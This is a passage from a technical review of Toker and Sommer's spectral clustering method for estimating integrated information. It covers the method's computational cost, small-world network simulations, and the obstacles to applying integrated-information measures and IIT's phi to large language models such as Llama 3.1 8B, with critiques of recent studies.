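A search's running time depends mainly on how many cuts it evaluates. Queyranne's algorithm evaluates $(n^3 + 2n - 3)/3$ cuts for $n$ nodes, which matches the counts Kitazono and colleagues give for 20, 50 and 64 nodes.

| Nodes | Exhaustive search | Queyranne's algorithm | Spectral clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 511 | 339 | 2,189 |
| 14 | 8,191 | 923 | 2,189 |
| 20 | 524,287 | 2,679 | 2,189 |
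| 50 | about $6 \times 10^{14}$ | 41,699 | 2,189 |
| 125 | about $2 \times 10^{37}$ | 651,124 | 2,189 |

Toker and Sommer timed the three searches on five networks of each size. Spectral clustering was the slowest on networks of 10 to 14 nodes. They attribute this to its fixed number of candidate cuts, which exceeds the number of possible cuts at 10 or 12 nodes. This can't fully explain the result at 14 nodes, where an exhaustive search evaluates almost four times as many cuts as spectral clustering does and still finished sooner. Repeating the clustering for every candidate presumably takes up the rest of the time.

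The fixed number of cuts becomes an advantage in larger networks, although each cut takes longer to evaluate. On Kitazono and colleagues' fitted curve, Queyranne's algorithm takes about two hours for 50 nodes and, if the curve still holds, about a week for 125. At the same speed per evaluation, Toker and Sommer's method would take about half an hour to evaluate 2,189 cuts of a 125-node network, which is consistent with their statement that it needs only minutes for large systems.

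Toker and Sommer tried Queyranne's algorithm with normalization on the monkeys' whole cortex, but it had not finished after two weeks. They report that normalization makes the algorithm's run time grow exponentially. This is puzzling, because the number of evaluations depends only on the number of nodes, and the normalization factor $K$ takes little time to compute.

### Efficiency, modularity and integration

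Toker and Sommer then used the method to test an old assumption in neuroscience, that short paths between regions help a brain integrate information and modular wiring limits this integration. The usual measure of short paths is global efficiency, which is 1 divided by the length of the shortest path between two nodes, averaged over all pairs of nodes.

Toker and Sommer started with ring-shaped networks of 100 nodes, each linked only to its near neighbors, with an average of six links per node. They then rewired each link to a random node with probability $p$, following a procedure by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz. The network is a regular lattice at $p = 0$ and random at $p = 1$. Intermediate values produce "small-world" networks, which have both tight local clusters and short paths between nodes. The simulations used 50 networks at each of 19 values of $p$, for a total of 950, all with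 the same number of links and the same coupling strength.

Integrated information had a correlation of 0.91 with global efficiency and $-0.90$ with modularity. It rose with $p$ and leveled off around $p = 0.4$, as efficiency did.

These two correlations are one finding, because rewiring raises efficiency and lowers modularity at the same time. The experiment can't show which of them matters, or whether either does. A simpler explanation is that rewiring strengthens the network's weakest balanced cut. In the original lattice, cutting the ring into two arcs severs only 12 of the 300 links, whereas a randomly rewired link has about an even chance of crossing any particular balanced cut. A measure of the loss at the weakest balanced cut should therefore rise with rewiring.

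Mediano and colleagues got a different pattern when they computed $\Phi^G$ for six eight-node networks with autoregressive signals. A simple one-way ring scored highest, and a fully connected network scored lowest. They compared this order with the networks' small-world index, which is high when a network combines tight clusters with short paths. They report a rank correlation of about $-0.4$ and draw the "counterintuitive conclusion" that more complex networks integrate less information. The $\Phi^G$ rankings they print give $-0.2$ instead, and with six networks neither value is distinguishable from zero. Still, the networks that graph theory counts as complex clearly didn't tend to score higher on $\Phi^G$.

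The order also runs against Toker and Sommer's correlation with efficiency. The fully connected network has a global efficiency of 1, the highest possible, while the one-way ring's is only 0.37. The difference lies in what each group held constant. Mediano and colleagues scaled every network to the same overall coupling, so each link in the ring had a weight of 0.9 and each link in the full network only 0.13. They conclude that $\Phi^G$ mainly reflects coupling strength. (It doesn't simply fall as links are added, however: in their random networks, $\Phi^G$ rose with the density of connections.)

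Among networks that had equal numbers of equally strong links and differed only in rewiring, the more efficient ones tended to integrate more information. Toker and Sommer cite this result in support of the idea that the highly modular cerebellum integrates little information compared with the thalamus and cortex, though they add that the idea must be tested experimentally. Those structures also differ in the number and strength of their connections, so the simulations provide little evidence about them.

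### Tests and uses since 2019

Independent evidence about the method is scarce. Mediano and colleagues mentioned it as a promising way to search large networks but did not test it. No other group appears to have repeated the comparison with exhaustive search. Toker and Sommer last updated their toolbox on February 9, 2019, two days after the paper came out.

Researchers who needed integrated information for large recordings have mostly avoided searching for the weakest cut. Onoda and Akama (2024), in *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep*, computed $\Phi^G$ from brain scans of 33 people falling asleep. They divided the brain into 100 regions, a size that spectral clustering can handle, but used only a subset to limit the computation. They also removed all influences between regions at once instead of looking for the weakest cut. $\Phi^G$ and a related measure fell as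 sleep deepened, though only under some analysis conditions. *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states* (2023) describes the full calculation as intractable and takes a similar shortcut with a different measure. It treats each of 100 groups of neurons as a separate part, which gives an upper bound. Other papers cite Toker and Sommer's work only in passing. For example, Shadi, Dyer and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-sensory integration in biological and artificial systems through an hourglass network architecture*, list it among large-scale studies of how brains combine the senses.

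The nearest thing to an outside test is in *When Wholes Resist Decomposition* (Bailey and Schneider, 2026), which tests a different measure and doesn't cite Toker and Sommer. It also splits a network by spectral clustering. Its graph uses the mutual information between each pair of signals, and its measure is the share of that information that crosses the cut. In simulations of 50 oscillators moving in perfect synchrony, all edges became nearly equal, so many cuts were equally good and the measure fluctuated even though the dynamics didn't change. Toker and Sommer's final step, comparing the candidate cuts by $\Phi^G/K$, gives some protection against this, but in a strongly synchronized recording all the candidates could be close to arbitrary.

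## What the method implies for artificial networks

An artificial neural network is in some ways easier to study than a brain. A researcher can record every unit exactly, for as long as necessary, and can set any unit to any value and observe the effect, but the network's size is a difficulty. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, each layer holds 4,096 numbers, one per unit, for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. A layer of that size has about $5 \times 10^{1232}$ bipartitions.

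### Computing the measure for one layer

Toker and Sommer's method would evaluate only 2,189 of these cuts. Based on Kitazono and colleagues' timings, one evaluation takes about a second at 125 nodes. If that time grows as the cube of the number of nodes, as it does for inverting a matrix, one evaluation at 4,096 nodes would take about nine hours, and the full set would take about two years on one machine. The cuts can be evaluated in parallel, so 2,189 machines would finish in nine hours, which is expensive but possible. It is unknown whether the best of those cuts would be close to the true minimum. Even at 300 nodes, the method usually put many nodes on the wrong side of the cut.

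Toker and Sommer simulated 100,000 time points for their 300-node networks. At the same ratio of time points to nodes, a network of 4,096 units would need about 1.4 million. If each token counts as one time point, that is the length of about ten novels, which a language model can read quickly. But chance relationships in the data inflate the estimate by about $n^2/4N$ nats, where $n$ is the number of units and $N$ the number of time points, and this error grows with the network even at a fixed ratio. It would be about 4.4 bits for 4,096 units, compared with 0.3 bits for 300 nodes. Keeping it at 0.3 bits would take about 19 million tokens. The real requirement is higher, because the formula assumes independent samples and neighboring tokens in a text are not independent.

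The regression formula for $\Phi^G$ is exact only for Gaussian signals. Many artificial networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and such signals are far from Gaussian. The formula can miss influences altogether. In the exclusive-or example from the first section, each unit's next value depends on both units together but correlates with neither alone, so a linear regression detects no influence.

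A deterministic network can also make $\Phi^G$ infinite. Suppose one unit produces fresh random values of variance 1 and another copies each value a step later. The past then determines the copy exactly, so its forecasting error is zero, and $\Phi^G$ is infinite because the formula divides by the determinant of the forecasting errors. Adding a little noise to the copy makes $\Phi^G$ finite, but its value then depends on how much noise is added. A noise variance of 0.01 gives 3.3 bits, and 0.0001 gives 6.6 bits. The unpredictability of text usually prevents an exact forecast from one token to the next. But the computation from one layer to the next involves no chance, so any forecasting error there comes from inputs the researcher left out or from fitting a linear formula to a nonlinear network.

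The choice of units matters even more. In the two-node network from the first section, each node takes half of the other's last value, and $\Phi^G$ is 0.415 bits. If we instead describe the network by the sum and the difference of its two nodes, the next sum is half the last sum plus noise, and the next difference is minus half the last difference plus noise. Neither depends on the other and the two noises are uncorrelated, so $\Phi^G$ is zero, even though the network hasn't changed. The neuron is arguably the natural unit in a brain, but in an artificial network a meaningful pattern is often spread over many units, and it's unclear whether the nodes should be single units, mixtures of units or larger components.

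Even once the units are settled, the method gives a value only for the set of nodes it receives. IIT requires finding the set with more integrated information than any overlapping set. A similar search with this method would have to compare about $10^{1233}$ subsets of the layer, each with its own weakest cut, and spectral clustering does not reduce the number of subsets.

### A positive value without a connection

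If a researcher overcame all these difficulties, the result would still not be IIT's own phi. Consider two units with no link between them. Both read the same stream of random numbers, but the second reads each number one step after the first. Each unit adds independent noise as strong as the input:

$$A_t = u_t + e_t, \qquad B_t = u_{t-1} + e'_t.$$

With all variances set to 1, each unit's own variance is 2. The last value of $A$ contains the number that $B$ is about to read, so it helps to forecast $B$. The best forecast gives it a weight of 0.5 and reduces the error variance of $B$ from 2 to 1.5. Nothing helps to forecast $A$. Hence

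$$\Phi^G = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{2 \times 2}{2 \times 1.5} \approx 0.21 \text{ bits}.$$

Setting $A$ to any value by hand would leave $B$ unchanged, so a measure based on intervention would find no influence.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer's activity at one token depends only on the layers below it, at that token and at earlier ones. So while the model reads a text, a layer's activity at one token doesn't affect the same layer's activity at the next. Any integrated information that Toker and Sommer's method measured in that layer from token to token would come from the shared text.

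Recording the shared input solves the problem in the small example. With the input as a third node, the cut that isolates $A$ loses no information and the minimum is zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, recording all 32 layers together would require 131,072 nodes.

### What it would take to compute IIT's own phi

An artificial network's full mechanism is available in its code and weights, unlike a brain's. The obstacle to computing IIT's own phi is the number of states. A layer of 4,096 binary units has about $10^{1233}$ of them, and units in real networks take many more than two values. Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, point out that continuous variables have infinitely many states, so nobody could put a system of such variables into every one.

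Krohn and Ostwald propose dropping the perturbations and calculating phi from a probability model, which a researcher could fit to recorded data. This makes the theory's formulas easier to apply but brings back the problem of shared input. A linear model fitted to the two units above would contain a link of weight 0.5 from $A$ to $B$.

The number of calculations is just as prohibitive. Researchers usually compute IIT's phi with PyPhi, a program that William Mayner and colleagues described in 2018. Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, states that the computing time for $n$ units is proportional to $n \cdot 53^n$. If four units took one second, ten would take about 1,750 years. For 4,096 units, the formula gives a number with more than 7,000 digits.

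### Feedforward networks and the hardware claim

IIT's defenders think they can often judge whether a system is conscious without this calculation. In a feedforward system, influence runs only one way, and IIT gives every such system a phi of zero. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, argue that a system without feedback cannot constrain itself and so does not exist for itself in the theory's sense. They add that, by a theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, such a system can in principle perform any computation. Intelligent behavior would then not be evidence of consciousness. The practical measure also differs from phi here, because a single one-way link between two units gives a positive $\Phi^G$.

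*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from the literature on IIT that shows how much phi depends on wiring. Three circuits, each made of three binary units, count eight input pulses and then produce an output. They pass through equivalent sequences of states, but their internal connections differ. One has a high phi, another has a lower phi, and the third splits into two smaller systems and has no phi as a whole.

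A language model is feedforward while it computes a single token, because activity passes only from the bottom layer to the top. But each token it generates becomes input for the next step, so activity in the top layer affects the bottom layer one step later. Stored intermediate results from earlier tokens feed only into higher layers, so the generated token is the only route back down. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that route carries at most about 17 bits per step. The model is therefore not feedforward when it generates text, and the argument that its phi is exactly zero fails, although such a narrow link may well keep phi low.

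IIT, however, applies to physical units, so a diagram of the software isn't enough to determine a system's integrated information. Albantakis and Tononi concede that digital computers are not strictly feedforward, but argue that a computer would break down into many small parts without meaningful causal structure, whatever program it runs. According to the theory, a silicon brain wired like a natural one would be conscious, while a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would not. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the computer's low integrated information to its transistors, each of which responds to only a tiny part of the machine.

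*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), by Findlay and colleagues, develops this argument. Kanai and Ma, in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), summarize it as saying that, according to IIT, a stored-program computer can reproduce everything another logical system does without having the same experience. IIT considers every level of description and keeps the one with the most phi, so the philosopher David Chalmers has asked why it doesn't find a high value at the level of the program. Campero and colleagues answer that phi is low at every level, because the program's causes still act through components such as a serial processor.

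Kanai and Ma reply as functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of. They object that treating hardware elements as the units is itself a choice made from outside the system. A mixture of hardware variables might capture the system's own organization better, and IIT could in principle use such units. They also question the rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of description. Without that rule, a simulation could have experiences at its own coarser level whatever happens in the transistors. Kanai and Ma don't claim to refute the rule, or that present computers have the right organization, but they do show that a low phi for the transistors is not enough to rule out consciousness in a system running on them.

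Shanahan makes a different point with a thought experiment. Tiny machines replace a person's neurons one by one, transferring each neuron's work to a program on an external computer, until the program runs the whole brain. The person's behavior never changes, but according to IIT, phi falls to almost nothing. If the person were Tononi, his digital twin would insist on being conscious for the same functional reasons as he does, and Tononi's high phi plays no part in causing him to say so. A defender of IIT can accept this and say that the twin is mistaken. But that answer casts doubt on people's reports of experience, which researchers rely on to test theories of consciousness.

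The choice of level has a large effect on estimates for language models. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) combined different theories and readings of the evidence in a probability model. Its estimates for current language models ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They warn that this range reflects the model's sensitivity to its assumptions and is not an empirical finding. Computing $\Phi^G$ for a layer's activations would not narrow the range much, because the value does not help determine which level counts.

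### Phi calculations on language models

Li gave four open language models questions from tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people think or intend, along with answers that people had written. Li then ran PyPhi on data from the models. Li reasoned that if phi tracks consciousness, better answers should come with higher phi.

Li simplified the data heavily to reduce thousands of units to a number PyPhi can handle. Li first replaced the model's vector for each answer token with a weighted average of its vectors for the question tokens, giving most weight to those that matched best. Principal component analysis, which finds the mixtures of units that vary most, then reduced the 4,096 or 8,192 numbers per token to four. Each of the four was set to 1 if it was above its own average and 0 otherwise, giving 16 possible states. Li counted the transitions between states and used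 their frequencies as the transition table for IIT 3.0 and 4.0.

The result was essentially null. In the final layer, no combination of model and task met Li's first criterion, which required better answers to have higher phi for more than 80% of the questions. Three deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B met it in four cases, with statistically significant differences. But Li tested about 400 combinations of layer, model, task and version of IIT, so a few cases could be due to chance. The IIT measures did not predict the scores convincingly in any of the four cases, and a plain summary of the same four-number vectors, unrelated to any theory of consciousness, usually predicted them better.

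Li's results are weak evidence for or against consciousness in language models. Li used IIT's formulas but filled the transition table with observed transitions instead of perturbing the model, and the four nodes are statistical mixtures, not physical units. Li describes the resulting network as hypothetical and says that even a positive result would not show that the model is conscious.

Toker and Sommer's method wouldn't require reducing a layer to four nodes, but it couldn't have handled all 4,096 units in Li's recordings. The recordings were at most about 1,000 tokens long, and a regression with that many units would fit so few samples perfectly.

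Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, used Li's reduction and rewarded a model during training for writing text with higher phi. Performance was limited, and they replaced phi with intrinsic information, a simpler quantity from the same theory. It measures how specifically a state determines its causes and effects, but it leaves out integration because it doesn't test whether the system is irreducible. With careful tuning, models trained on it wrote answers up to 31% shorter at similar accuracy.

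### Synergy between pairs of attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) instead measured two kinds of information that a model's components carry about their own future. Redundant information is available from either of two components alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. In most of the models, the components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they were experts, subnetworks that the model selects from for each token.

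Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had each model write 100-token responses to prompts from six categories of cognitive task. They recorded only the overall size of each head's output at every token, then used these values to calculate synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads. They averaged the results across each head's pairs to rank the heads from most redundant to most synergistic. Heads in the middle layers tended to be synergistic, and those in the early and late layers redundant. In Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from its training, this pattern was absent at the start and emerged as the model learned.

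Switching heads off in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise lowered scores on a mathematics test most when it was added to the most synergistic quarter of heads, less when it was added to random heads, and least when it was added to redundant heads. In one model, reinforcement learning improved scores more when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated only the redundant half or a random half. Ordinary training on worked examples showed no such difference.

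These experiments show that the ranking identifies heads that matter, but they don't show that synergy is the reason. Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so position could explain part of the effect. Comparing synergistic heads with less synergistic ones from the same layers would help separate the effect of synergy from that of position.

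The analysis used pairs of heads because larger groups quickly become unmanageable. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables. Two sources of information give four terms, three give 18, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million. Using pairs misses information that heads carry only in groups of three or more.

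High pairwise synergy also doesn't imply that the whole network is integrated, since two unconnected networks can each be full of synergistic pairs. Neither Li nor Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues computed phi for a whole network.

Toker and Sommer's method could provide a whole-network value of $\Phi^G$ with attention heads as the nodes. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so the calculation would need about 340,000 tokens to match the ratio of samples to nodes in Toker and Sommer's largest simulations. Evaluating the 2,189 cuts would take about two weeks on one machine. The value would still not separate real influence between heads from the effect of their shared input text.
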